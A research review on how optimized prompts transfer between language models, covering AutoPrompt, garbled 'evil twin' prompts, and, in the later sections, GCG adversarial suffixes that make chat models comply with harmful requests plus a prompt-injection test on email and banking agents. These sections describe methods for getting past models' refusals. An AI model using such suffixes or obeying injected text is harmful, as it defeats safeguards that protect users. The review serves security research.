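Rakotonirina and colleagues tested fact retrieval in 15 models with 60 million to 1.5 billion parameters. These included masked models such as BERT, which use the words on both sides of a blank; models such as GPT-2, which only predict the next word; and models such as T5 and BART, which process the whole input before generating an answer. To compare them fairly, the researchers kept only the 25,358 test facts whose answers were in every model's vocabulary.

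When each model used prompts made for it, hand-written prompts averaged 22.0%, AutoPrompt 32.6% and soft prompts 43.4%. But AutoPrompt scored below the hand-written prompts on GPT-2 large, GPT-2 XL and BART-large.

The next table shows how the other models performed with the prompts found on BERT-base, the model with the highest AutoPrompt score. The last column gives the results of a search that used two models.

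| Model tested | Hand-written | Own AutoPrompt | BERT-base's prompts | BERT-base and T5-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 34.8% | 50.1% | 50.1% | 41.1% |
| BERT-large | 35.8% | 49.5% | 47.0% | 40.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 31.6% | 44.1% | 37.8% | 38.6% |
| T5-large | 28.2% | 42.0% | 32.3% | 44.5% |
| GPT-2 | 7.2% | 11.4% | 4.7% | 10.2% |
| Average of all 15 | 22.0% | 32.6% | 26.9% | 29.5% |

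Prompts optimized for BERT-base beat hand-written prompts by 15.3 points on that model. On the 14 other models, the gain averages 4.1 points, about a quarter as much, and is positive for 12 of them. The prompts transferred best to BERT-large and worst to GPT-2, which did poorly even with prompts optimized for it.

Even the accuracy that survives transfer may not come from recall. A baseline that ignores the subject and always gives the relation's most common answer also scores 26.9%. BERT-base's prompts match that score only when the average includes BERT-base itself, and without it they score 25.2%. Rakotonirina and colleagues point out that the baseline has an unfair advantage, because finding the most common answer requires partial access to the test answers. When Zhong and colleagues took the most common answers from the training facts instead, they got 17.3% on the larger, unfiltered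 test. The comparison still shows that scores this high are possible without knowing anything about the people and places in question, though it doesn't show that the transferred prompts are useless. A prompt containing "consecrated" might well make several models answer "bishop", and a transfer test would count that as a success.

### Why nonsense traveled better in one study

Both studies found that prompts usually work less well on a different model, but the drop was much larger for prompts that retrieve facts. This is probably because the tasks differ. A film review already contains the evidence, so the prompt only has to get the model to choose between two opinion words. A fact prompt has to specify which of 41 relations to complete, and the answer can be any of 11,511 words. An error too small to stop the model from ranking "great" above "terrible" can easily make it answer with a nationality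 instead of a country.

The choice of models also matters. Deng and colleagues used only two families, which split text into the same word pieces, and all their models could do the task reasonably well. Rakotonirina and colleagues included families with different vocabularies, and AutoPrompt barely worked on GPT-2 in the first place. The searches also differed. RLPrompt wrote its prompts with a language model and rewarded correct classifications, while AutoPrompt swapped tokens to raise the probability of the right answer. Neither team tested how both kinds of prompt transfer on both tasks, so it is unknown how much each difference contributed.

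### A second model to select the tokens

Rakotonirina and colleagues improved transfer by using different models for AutoPrompt's two phases. One model's gradients propose tokens, and another model selects among them. A token that only suits the first model's quirks should then be less likely to be selected. Nakkiran had instead used additional image classifiers to find perturbations that would not transfer.

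When BERT-base proposed prompts and T5-large selected among them, the average rose from 26.9% to 29.5%. That figure includes the two models used in the search, but the average for the 13 others also rose, from 24.7% with BERT-base's prompts to 27.4%. The BERT family did worse, with BERT-base dropping by 9 points. T5-large scored 44.5% with the shared prompts and 42.0% with its own, which suggests that its own search had been getting stuck on poor candidates. The average also rose, from 19.9% to 21.7%, on a harder set of facts that excluded answers the names give away.

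Other combinations were less successful. BERT-base with GPT-2 medium as the selector gave 27.0%, almost no change. With T5-large proposing and GPT-2 medium selecting, the average was 16.0%, lower than the 18.9% that each achieved alone. The selector can only choose among the proposer's tokens, so a good selector can't make up for a poor proposer. T5-large's prompts already transferred badly, and GPT-2 medium, which scored only 18.6% with its own prompts, was probably a poor selector.

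Further tests support this explanation. Rakotonirina and colleagues paired BERT-base with each of 15 models, with one model proposing tokens and the other selecting them. The 15 models' accuracy with their own prompts correlated more strongly with the result when they proposed tokens (0.49) than when they selected them (0.22).

### What the portable prompts looked like

The prompts from the successful combination still looked like nonsense. For retrieving manufacturers, BERT-base alone had produced "isn altitudes binary marketed by", and the combination produced "devised by billion fielding maker". Rakotonirina and colleagues therefore used measurements to look for differences between the two sets of prompts.

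The portable prompts were 86.0% real English words, compared with 81.7% for BERT-base's. This could matter because AutoPrompt can join word pieces into strings such as "slalomgraphers", which another model may split differently. The portable prompts also depended slightly less on word order, keeping 27.9% of their accuracy after random shuffling, compared with 23.0% for BERT-base's. Deleting the last token did less damage to them, so they depended less on a single position.

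The researchers had also expected portable prompts to be closer in meaning to the hand-written ones, but they were further away. Real words don't guarantee transfer either. The prompts from BERT-base and GPT-2 medium together contained an even higher share of real words (88.6%) but transferred hardly better than those from BERT-base alone. These measurements don't show that any trait causes a prompt to transfer, and the lower sensitivity to order may simply come from T5-large.

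Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) later analyzed machine-made prompts for six models, token by token, in *Evil twins are not that evil*. They could delete a few tokens without effect and replace others with unrelated words. The rest were keywords at least loosely related in meaning to the model's output. "Maker" and "marketed by" look like such keywords, and they could also work on other models trained on English.

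## Nonsense text that models read as ordinary instructions

AutoPrompt looks for strings that produce correct answers. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) instead start from a readable prompt and look for a garbled string that makes the model answer as it would have answered the original. They call this string an evil twin because it has the same effect on the model but people can't read it.

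An evil twin is supposed to be equivalent to the original prompt, not better than it. If it also works on another model, that model must be recovering the original request from the string. The string might use a hidden language that models share and people don't know, or it might be badly damaged ordinary text in which enough words survive to convey the request.

### Matching the answers

A model can answer the same prompt in many ways. Write P(d | p) for the probability that it gives the answer d after the prompt p. Two prompts are equivalent if they give every answer the same probability. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far they are from that. For an original prompt p* and a candidate p, it is

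KL(p* ‖ p) = E[ log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p) ]

where the average E runs over the answers that the model gives to p*. The KL divergence is the average drop in the log probability of those answers when the candidate replaces the original. It is zero only when the two prompts are equivalent.

Nobody can average over all possible answers, but there is a practical way to minimize the divergence:

1. Let the model answer p* many times. Melamed and colleagues collected 100 answers, d₁ to d₁₀₀.
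2. Estimate the divergence by averaging log P(dᵢ | p*) − log P(dᵢ | p) over these answers.
3. Drop the first term. It does not contain p, so it is the same for every candidate.
4. Minimize what is left, −Σ log P(dᵢ | p). This means finding the prompt that makes the 100 collected answers most likely.

Suppose a model answers a prompt with "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time. With one candidate prompt, the model gives each answer 50% of the time. This candidate's KL divergence is 0.193, and the original prompt's answers have an average log probability of −0.693 under it. With another candidate, the model answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. The divergence is then 0.026, and the average log probability is −0.526. The second candidate's log probability is 0.167 higher and its divergence is 0.167 lower.

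Melamed and colleagues run the search with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method related to AutoPrompt that considers token swaps at every position in each step instead of at one position. A cold start begins with arbitrary tokens. For a warm start, they give GPT-4 the collected answers, ask it for a prompt that could have produced them, and begin with that prompt.

For the prompt "Describe the star formation process", the search on the open chat model Vicuna-7B found a string that, apart from some Cyrillic letters, reads "Produ bundcules cation of stars efect". Its divergence from the original prompt was 4.4. Assuming natural logarithms, a typical answer to the original prompt is about 80 times less probable after this string, or about 4% less probable per token if the answer has 100 tokens. GPT-4's readable guess, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", had a divergence of 16.3.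 Over 100 prompts, warm-started strings had a lower divergence than GPT-4's guesses 92% of the time, and cold-started strings did about half the time.

The search produces nonsense because its objective doesn't reward readable text. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, explain this with Bayes' rule. The probability of a question given its answer depends on how well the question predicts the answer and how plausible the question is as text. The usual objective leaves out plausibility. They used the small model Llama-3.2-1B to add it back, and began each search from a readable guess. For the answer "Roger Federer", they got "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page". Their questions predicted the answers slightly less well than real questions did.

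Adding plausibility to GCG still produced gibberish when the search began from random tokens. Melamed and colleagues had also tried rewarding fluency, which gave more readable strings that matched the original less closely. The nonsense therefore comes at least partly from the search method and doesn't show that models prefer garbled text.

### Transfer between chat models and between sizes

Melamed and colleagues gave 100 strings optimized on Vicuna-7B to other models. GPT-4 rated how well each response answered the original prompt, on a scale from 1 to 3. It gave the top rating to 75 responses from Gemini Pro, 71 from Vicuna-7B itself, 62 from GPT-4, 54 from Claude 3 Sonnet and 36 from Claude 3 Haiku. Gemini Pro did slightly better than the source model, perhaps because a stronger model is better at working out damaged text. Its higher score would be strange if the strings relied on Vicuna's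 quirks.

These strings all came from warm starts, and many keep long pieces of GPT-4's wording. The string for a prompt about listening skills still contains "difference between active and regular listening". For a question about the saying "I see not the waves but the hand of God", the search on Vicuna-7B returned GPT-4's English sentence unchanged. Melamed and colleagues did not test shuffled versions of the original prompts, so the ratings can't show how much the search contributed to transfer.

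Melamed and colleagues used cold starts, which have no English wording to preserve, to study model size. The Pythia models were trained on the same text in the same order and differ only in their number of parameters. The table gives the average KL divergence (lower is better) for three of the seven sizes tested.

| Strings found on | Tested on 70 million | Tested on 410 million | Tested on 6.9 billion |
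|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 13.3 | 22.9 | 28.5 |
| 410 million | 16.7 | 16.2 | 22.5 |
| 6.9 billion | 18.0 | 20.9 | 19.7 |

Melamed and colleagues conclude that strings transfer very well from larger to smaller models and less well in the other direction. Deng and colleagues had concluded the opposite for their film-review prompts. The choice of baseline matters here, as it did for those prompts, because the divergence tends to be lower on small models regardless of the string.

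If each string is instead compared with the recipient model's own strings, the table gives little reason to expect better transfer from small models to large ones or the reverse. On the largest model, strings from the 410-million model are 14% worse than the largest model's own, while strings from the largest model are 29% worse on the 410-million model. Strings from the smallest model are 44% worse on the largest, and the reverse transfer is 35% worse. The search may also work less well on large models, which would make it easier for transferred strings to come close to the large models' own.

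### Taking the strings apart

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina and colleagues edited such strings one token at a time. To make each string, they had a model continue a Wikipedia passage, then searched for ten tokens that made it write exactly the same continuation, usually about eight tokens long. Their main analysis covers 208 strings for Pythia-6.9B.

About 73% of the strings still worked after losing at least one token, and these lost 2.6 tokens on average. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and foreign characters made up 46.6% of the deleted tokens but 24.1% of those that remained. The search had to fill ten token positions, so some tokens were probably padding.

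The last token was almost impossible to delete or replace. It usually leads naturally into the continuation. The last token and the first token of the continuation appear next to each other in the training text about as often as pairs in ordinary prose do, whereas most pairs inside the strings never appear there.

Rakotonirina and colleagues then tried 10,000 common tokens in each remaining position. Half of the tokens had 15 or fewer substitutes that left the continuation unchanged, and these substitutes were often related in meaning to the original, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". Other tokens had hundreds of unrelated substitutes. Some replacements changed the continuation in a sensible way. When "Toronto" replaced "Phoenix" in one garbled string, the model wrote about the largest city in Canada instead of the largest city in Arizona. The model evidently used the city's name with its normal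 meaning, even though the surrounding text was nonsense.

The order of the tokens in these strings matters, which suggests that the strings aren't just loose collections of keywords. Randomly shuffling the tokens produced a continuation with almost nothing in common with the original one. The BLEU overlap was 0.03, where 1 means identical text, and 0.06 if the last token stayed in place. This may be partly because shuffling separates pieces of the same word.

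Models can also respond to a few words and a suitable ending in ordinary text, much as they do in machine-made strings. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete an average of 61% of the tokens in the Wikipedia passages without changing the continuation. Shuffling the remaining tokens reduced the overlap to 0.02.

One result seems to contradict the keyword explanation. Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens near the start of each prompt with a placeholder for an unknown word. This usually changed the model's behavior more for evil twins than for the original prompts, so they rejected the idea that a few related words determine the model's behavior and the rest can be ignored. However, they measured the change with KL divergence, which registers every small change in the probabilities, whereas Rakotonirina and colleagues only checked whether the most probable continuation stayed the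 same. The placeholder is also an unusual token that may itself disturb the model.

*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) deleted tokens instead of replacing them. Across 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters, one token usually mattered far more than the others. It was most often punctuation in the base models, and otherwise most often a noun. Readable prompts showed the same pattern.

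The study also found that models produce similar outputs from the two kinds of text but process them in partly different ways. A simple classifier could tell garbled prompts from readable ones using a small number of the model's internal values. In chat-trained models, the predictions for a prompt and its twin diverged in the middle layers and converged again in the last few.

### Garbled facts and readable questions

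Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue for the hidden-language explanation in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, a title adapted from that of Ilyas and colleagues' paper on image perturbations.

Duan and colleagues take a normal sentence S and search for a garbled string that a model can turn back into S when asked to translate it into natural language. The search starts with the words of S shuffled and special characters inserted among them. At each step, it uses gradients from two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B, to find candidate single-token changes, then keeps the one that makes S most probable across both models together.

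They tested the strings by giving models a garbled text followed by a question in plain English. One dataset contains facts about made-up companies and people, so a model can't answer from memory. The other has 100 fairly easy math word problems. The five models that took no part in the search were Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Gemma-2-9B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

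| Dataset | Models | Natural text | Search result | Shuffled words with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Two used in the search | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Invented facts | Five others | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Math problems | Two used in the search | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Math problems | Five others | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

The strings for the invented facts worked better on the models used in the search, but the other models did better on the math problems, both in absolute terms and relative to their scores on natural text. Llama-3-70B still solved 75% of the garbled problems. As with Gemini Pro, the model that interprets a string best may not be one that was used to make it.

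Duan and colleagues also used garbled text for training. They took LIMA, a set of 1,000 instructions with good answers, replaced the instructions with garbled versions and left the answers readable. Three models trained on this set won 49.8%, 47.1% and 52.2% of comparisons against the same models trained on readable instructions, where 50% would be a tie.

On MixEval, a collection of questions with known answers, Llama-3-70B scored 0.748 after training on garbled instructions and 0.760 after training on readable ones. It scored 0.627 when random tokens replaced the instructions in training and 0.631 when there were no instructions. Gemma-2-9B scored 0.605 with either garbled or readable instructions and 0.582 with none. Models can evidently learn a lot from good answers alone. Garbled instructions improved the scores further, especially for the larger model, but Duan and colleagues did not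 train a model on shuffled instructions, so scrambled English might have worked as well.

### Hidden language or damaged text

One of the math problems begins "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms." The garbled version contains a lot of nonsense, including "algebra dinner", but it keeps "Carly", "collected", "starfish", "seastar", "arms" and all three numbers, so a patient person could make a reasonable guess at the original.

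Duan and colleagues' analysis supports the keyword explanation. They deleted tokens one by one and found that those from the original sentence generally influenced the model most. They also report that the search performed much worse when they excluded the original words from both its starting text and its possible replacements. If models shared a rich hidden vocabulary, the search should have been able to use it, although a better search might still find one.

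The shuffled text in the table was a control for this explanation. Putting the original words in random order and mixing them with noise was not enough to match the search's scores. On the math problems, order matters because the model has to connect each number with the right object. Carly's seven starfish have 5 arms each and her seastar has 14, which makes 49 in total, but a model that swaps the two arm counts will answer 103.

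But the control is also the text the search started from, so the search could improve it by moving related words closer together, removing misleading noise or adding a synonym, and still leave it partly damaged. In a garbled sentence about a company's new sustainable packaging, for example, the search added "nouvelles", French for "new", and "packstoff", German for "packaging material".

Something similar happens with evil twins from cold starts. The string for "When were atomic weapons first used?" contains the Spanish word for "when", the word "nuclear" and most of a Russian word for "used". The search didn't start from English text, so it must have found these words because of their meaning. They look strange together, but each belongs to a human language that the models saw in training.

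A more informative control would keep the meaningful words in place and replace every other token with a random one. A drop in accuracy would mean that the replaced tokens had contributed something people can't see, while no change would mean they were padding.

In another comparison, Duan and colleagues kept only the most influential 30%, 50% or 70% of the tokens in the original problem, with or without random tokens added. Llama-3-70B solved at most 28% of these problems. But the shortened versions can lose facts needed for the answer, so low scores on them don't count against the keyword explanation. In Carly's problem, for example, even the 70% version leaves out the number 14, so no reader could solve it.

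A search that only deletes text can also produce useful unnatural prompts. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) describes taking ordinary prompts that contain worked examples and removing parts until they no longer read as natural language. The shortened prompts matched the results of earlier prompt optimizers on various tasks. We don't need a hidden vocabulary to explain this, because all the remaining text comes from a readable prompt.

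On balance, treating twins as damaged text explains most of the evidence. It explains why they transfer between models, since different models have learned the same words, and why they work poorly when those words are missing. It does not yet explain why twins are so sensitive to changes in their apparently meaningless tokens. Those tokens may adjust the source model's probabilities in ways that have little to do with the request.

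### Tests on newer models

In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, Kang, He and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can read scrambled text without any optimization. They took 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, put the characters in every possible wrong order, and asked twelve models to restore the expression and explain it. Without written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash restored 30.5% of them, DeepSeek-V3.2 restored 20.1% and Claude Haiku 4.5 restored 18.0%. The models often gave a suitable explanation even when they got the order wrong.

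This makes it plausible that models can use the words in a garbled prompt without first reconstructing the sentence. But the pieces probably need some meaning of their own. Average recovery was 25.2% in Simplified Chinese, where single characters usually carry meaning, and 5.7% in Korean, where written syllables carry much less.

In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) used newer models, including Qwen3.5 and OLMo-3, to search for readable instructions that improved accuracy but had nothing to do with the task, such as an unusual persona or ritual. These prompts can transfer unevenly between models. On grade-school math, Qwen3.5-0.8B reached 37.8% accuracy with a prompt found on OLMo-3-7B, compared with 53.2% with a prompt found on Qwen3.5-0.8B itself. Llama-3.2-1B lost only about 2 points in the same comparison.

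They then replaced the readable instructions with gibberish, keeping only enough English to specify the answer format. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% with gibberish and 54.4% with the readable but unrelated prompts. The three smaller models scored between 29% and 36% with gibberish, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The gibberish may have contributed little to the largest model's good result, since the prompts still included the formatting instruction in English.

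Gibberish did much worse when the goal was to make the model always choose option A. Readable prompts about being first got Qwen3.5-27B to choose it 99.7% of the time, compared with only 56.7% for gibberish. This fits the keyword explanation, because the gibberish contained no words that could point the model to the first option.

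## Adversarial suffixes on chat models

An adversarial suffix is a string added to the end of a message to make a chat model respond in a way it otherwise wouldn't. Most research concerns suffixes that make a model comply with harmful requests it was trained to refuse. The strings usually look like nonsense. Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about how often a suffix found on one model works on others. The answer determines whether attackers can use open models to find suffixes that work on closed ones.

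### A suffix that makes a model answer in German

The usual method is GCG, the gradient-guided token search that also produced the evil twins. To find one suffix for many prompts, GCG sums the error over all of them.

The suffix that makes a model answer in German comes from *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis from ETH Zurich that takes the goal of the search from inside the model:

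1. Run the model on German questions and answers and on their English counterparts, and record its internal values. The average difference between the two sets is a steering vector, which points toward German.
2. Run the model on an ordinary English prompt, add the steering vector to its internal values, and record the result as the target.
3. Search for a suffix that produces similar values without anyone editing the model's internals.

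The search looks for the suffix s with the smallest value of

Σ ‖ a(x + s) − t(x) ‖²

where the sum runs over the prompts x, a(x + s) stands for the internal values when s follows the prompt, and t(x) for the target values. The suffix can only be as good as its target. Adding the steering vector directly to Gemma-2-2B produced German answers to 90% of 30 prompts.

The next table gives the share of answers that a language detector classified as German. The recipients got the same 20 prompts that the search used.

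| Source model | 20 search prompts | 30 new prompts | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 90% | 73% | Gemma-1.1-2B 65%, Gemma-2-9B 5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 95% | 80% | Qwen2.5-1.5B 95%, Qwen3-4B 60% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95% | 97% | Llama-3.2-1B 95% |

Another version of the experiment shows that the larger model, Gemma-2-9B, can be steered this way despite its 5% result. Halfway through the search on Gemma-2-2B, a second language model rewrote the suffix as fluent text, and the search continued from there. The resulting suffixes worked on all 30 new prompts on Gemma-2-9B and on 83% of them on Gemma-1.1-2B. The original suffix had fitted Gemma-2-2B too closely. The rewriting probably helped by adding words with an ordinary meaning, which also seem to help evil twins transfer between models.

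These are small samples, mostly from a single run, and every recipient model belongs to the same family as its source. Suffixes from the same search transferred much worse when the goal was to prevent refusals. A suffix found on Gemma-2-2B got harmful answers to 45.5% of the 22 requests used in the search, but to only 9.1% on Gemma-1.1-2B and none on Gemma-2-9B. Rewriting the suffix halfway through the search didn't help.

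The success rate in the refusal experiment also depends heavily on the scorer. The 45.5% comes from a classifier that judges whether an answer is harmful. The thesis reports 95.5% for the same suffix when every answer without a stock refusal phrase counts as a success.

### The 2023 claim

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced the GCG search and claimed that the suffixes it finds can be universal and transferable. A universal suffix works with many different requests, and a transferable suffix works on models not used in the search.

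The evidence for the first claim was strong. A suffix optimized on 25 harmful requests was tried on 100 new ones. It succeeded on 98% of them with the open model Vicuna-7B and on 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat.

To test whether suffixes transfer to other models, the researchers searched for them on two sizes of Vicuna at once, and in another run on Vicuna and two Guanaco models together. They then added the suffixes to 388 new requests and sent these to closed models. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

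| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| With a simple hand-written addition | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| At least one of several suffixes works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

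Suffixes clearly transferred to some of these models, but hardly at all to Claude 2. The bottom row gives an attacker's chance of success with several attempts, so it overstates how often any single suffix works. PaLM-2's figures are also inflated, because Zou and colleagues checked eight answers to each request and counted a success if any complied.

They suggested that transfer to the GPT models was high because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers. Shared training data is a plausible reason, as it was for image classifiers. But suffixes found on Llama models trained on Claude's answers had the highest average success across the closed models, so imitation of ChatGPT probably isn't the whole explanation.

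A longer search did not always improve transfer. During the run on four models, success on the closed models rose in the first half and then began to fall, although the suffix still fitted the source models at least as well. Zou and colleagues took this as a sign of overfitting. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports a similar pattern for transfer between requests. In a comparison of only 15 suffixes, those that fitted their original request poorly succeeded on other requests 71.3% of the time, compared with 46.3% for those that fitted it well.

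### The retest on 13 open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search on the three combinations of source models whose suffixes had transferred best in 2023. They ran it three times for each combination and tested the suffixes on 13 open models.

Their measure was stricter in two ways. They subtracted the success rate without a suffix, so a model that complies anyway would not count as evidence of transfer. They also judged the answers with a safety classifier, whereas the 2023 study had looked for refusal phrases.

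The results also depended on which models were given the suffixes. Six of the 13 models had gone through preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. The others had mostly learned to refuse by imitating examples.

The mean change was zero on three of the preference-trained models, Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B and Starling-7B-β. Without a suffix, these models gave no harmful answers to requests from the same benchmark, so a mean change of zero implies that they gave none with the suffixes either. Some suffixes transferred to MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B, which had no preference training. OpenChat-3.5-7B also had no preference training but resisted the suffixes, so the type of training can't explain every case.

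Meade and colleagues then searched for suffixes on the preference-trained models themselves. Suffixes found on Llama2-7B failed on Llama2-13B, and vice versa. Often the suffixes had little effect even on the model they were found on. Those found on Llama2-13B raised its attack success rate by an average of only 4 points. When the team searched on both Llama2 models together, two of the three suffixes got no harmful answers from either model.

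The paper states that its results "are not contradictory" to the 2023 data, and its replication shows how both sets of results can be correct. For Llama-2-7B, the table compares the rates reported in 2023 with the rates for three new suffixes, all measured with the original phrase check.

| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 2023 study | Best of three new suffixes | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests used in the search | 88% | 84.6% | 50.0% |
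| New requests | 84% | 59.7% | 38.0% |

A good run can come close to the published rate on the requests used in the search, but a typical run does much worse. Meade and colleagues also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They argue that most GCG runs fail to find a widely transferable suffix, and that a suffix optimized on one set of source models doesn't work on most other models. They don't claim that widely transferable suffixes are impossible.

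They also found that a model can refuse ordinary harmful requests and still be easy to attack. They trained a Llama2 base model to imitate the answers of Llama2-7B-Chat. Without a suffix, the imitator gave harmful answers to 0.2% of requests on average across five benchmarks, compared with 0% for the original. Yet suffixes optimized directly on the imitator succeeded more often than those optimized on the original, and the search found them in fewer steps.

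### What predicts transfer

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked for measurable differences between suffixes that transfer and those that don't. They relied on an earlier finding that a model's tendency to refuse is linked to one direction in its activations. They computed this refusal direction, v, by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones.

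Write a(p) for the model's internal values after the request p, and a(p + s) for the values once the suffix s follows it. Ball and colleagues tested four possible predictors:

- **Refusal connectivity** is ⟨a(p), v⟩, which measures how strongly the request alone activates the refusal direction.
- **Suffix push** is ⟨a(p), v⟩ − ⟨a(p + s), v⟩, the amount by which the suffix reduces that activation.
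- **Orthogonal shift** is the size of the change that the suffix causes in all other directions.
- **Semantic similarity** measures how close in meaning a new request is to the one for which the search found the suffix.

They used four open models and 100 harmful requests. For each model, they generated 100 suffixes per request and tried each of the 10,000 suffixes on the 99 requests it had not been optimized for, giving 990,000 results per model. They analyzed the results with a logistic regression that allows for some requests being easier targets and some suffixes being stronger overall. The last column of the table covers 9,900 results from suffixes found on Llama-3.2-1B and tested on Qwen-2.5-3B.

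| Predictor | Qwen-2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama 3.2 to Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 | 1.34 |
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) | −1.26 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Each number is the change in the log odds of success when that predictor rises by one standard deviation and the other predictors are at their average. If a request and suffix have a 5% chance of success, raising push by one standard deviation would increase the chance to about 53% on Qwen and 13% on Llama 3.2. Push had the largest effect on every model except Vicuna, where refusal connectivity had a larger one. The effect of the orthogonal shift was smaller, and it was positive on some models and negative on others.

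In a separate analysis, Ball and colleagues found that semantic similarity had a positive but mostly small effect, with coefficients between 0.04 and 0.65, and accounted for less than 5% of the variation in success. A suffix found for one request is therefore only slightly more likely to work on a similar request than on an unrelated one.

Most of this evidence concerns transfer between requests on the same model. Ball and colleagues studied transfer between models for only one pair. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama 3.2. Successes on Llama 3.2 were so rare that no predictor was statistically significant. They describe the difference as better transfer from a more aligned model to a less aligned one. But Qwen was also the easiest of the four models to attack with its own suffixes, so the difference may come from Qwen being easier to attack in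 general.

Push also has limited use for forecasting. To measure it, researchers have to run the request with the suffix and read the model's internal values, and by then they could just read the model's answer. Push is more useful as evidence of how suffixes work. A suffix can work on two models even if it produces different internal values in each, as long as it moves both away from refusal.

Two experiments tested whether these links are causal. Rewording requests to activate the refusal direction more strongly tended to make suffixes less successful, but the correlations were weak, at −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. Making the search favor a larger push raised its success rate on Llama 3.2 from 1.4% to 2.1% at best. The direction of both effects fits the explanation, but they are much smaller than the regression might suggest.

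### Why transfer is not improvement

A suffix that makes several models comply with harmful requests exploits a weakness they share. It adds no fact or reason that should change the answer, and the request is as harmful as before. As with the image perturbations, success on more models shows only that the weakness is more widespread.

This judgment depends on the goal of the search, which can also be a useful one. The German suffix gives some users what they want, though a plain request for German would probably work as well. Dinh Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, searched for suffixes that make a model answer from a supplied document even when the document conflicts with what the model learned in training. This could help when the model's knowledge is out of date.

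The tests used false documents, such as one stating that the BBC develops macOS, to show whether the model was using the document or its own knowledge. On cases where Gemma-2-9B had rejected the document, suffixes made for each case changed 97.8% of its answers, while the best of ten hand-written instructions changed 99.4%. On Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the suffixes did better than the instructions. These changes improve the answers only if the document is right.

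### Why a suffix may fail to transfer

A suffix's failure on another model is evidence of that model's robustness only if the suffix worked on its source. Two of the three suffixes for the Llama2 pair didn't work on their source, so testing them on another model can't show whether that model is robust.

If the suffix worked on its source model but not on the recipient, a new search on the recipient can help explain why. If that search succeeds, the recipient has a similar weakness, but exploiting it takes a different string. The German experiment led to the same conclusion in a different way, since one suffix had no effect on Gemma-2-9B but another with the same goal did.

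A failed search on the recipient is harder to interpret, because the model may be robust or the search may be too weak to find a suffix that works. Meade and colleagues used only GCG and stopped each search after 24 hours. Their results show that Llama2 resists GCG within that limit, but a stronger search might succeed.

Even a small change to a model can stop a suffix from working. *Snare* (2026) found that suffixes optimized on three base models stopped working entirely after those models received light additional training. That training may have removed the weakness or only changed which strings exploit it.

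### Tests on newer models

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested whether attack strings optimized on the small open model Qwen3-4B transfer to several commercial models. The models ran as agents that handle tasks such as email and banking, and the attack text was hidden in material that the agents read. The test used cases in which the attack had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B, so any failure to transfer can't be explained by the attack never having worked there. The table gives success rates for strings made for one task and for strings made to work on many.

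| Model | Made for one task | Made for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B with extended reasoning | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

The strings kept about a third to three quarters of their success on other Qwen models and lost nearly all of it on models outside the family. Even the rates within the family may overstate transfer, because no baseline was subtracted from them. The hidden text includes the attacker's request in plain English, which an agent may follow without the optimized tokens. On Qwen3-4B, the plain request alone succeeded about 20 to 25% of the time in two of the four areas of work.

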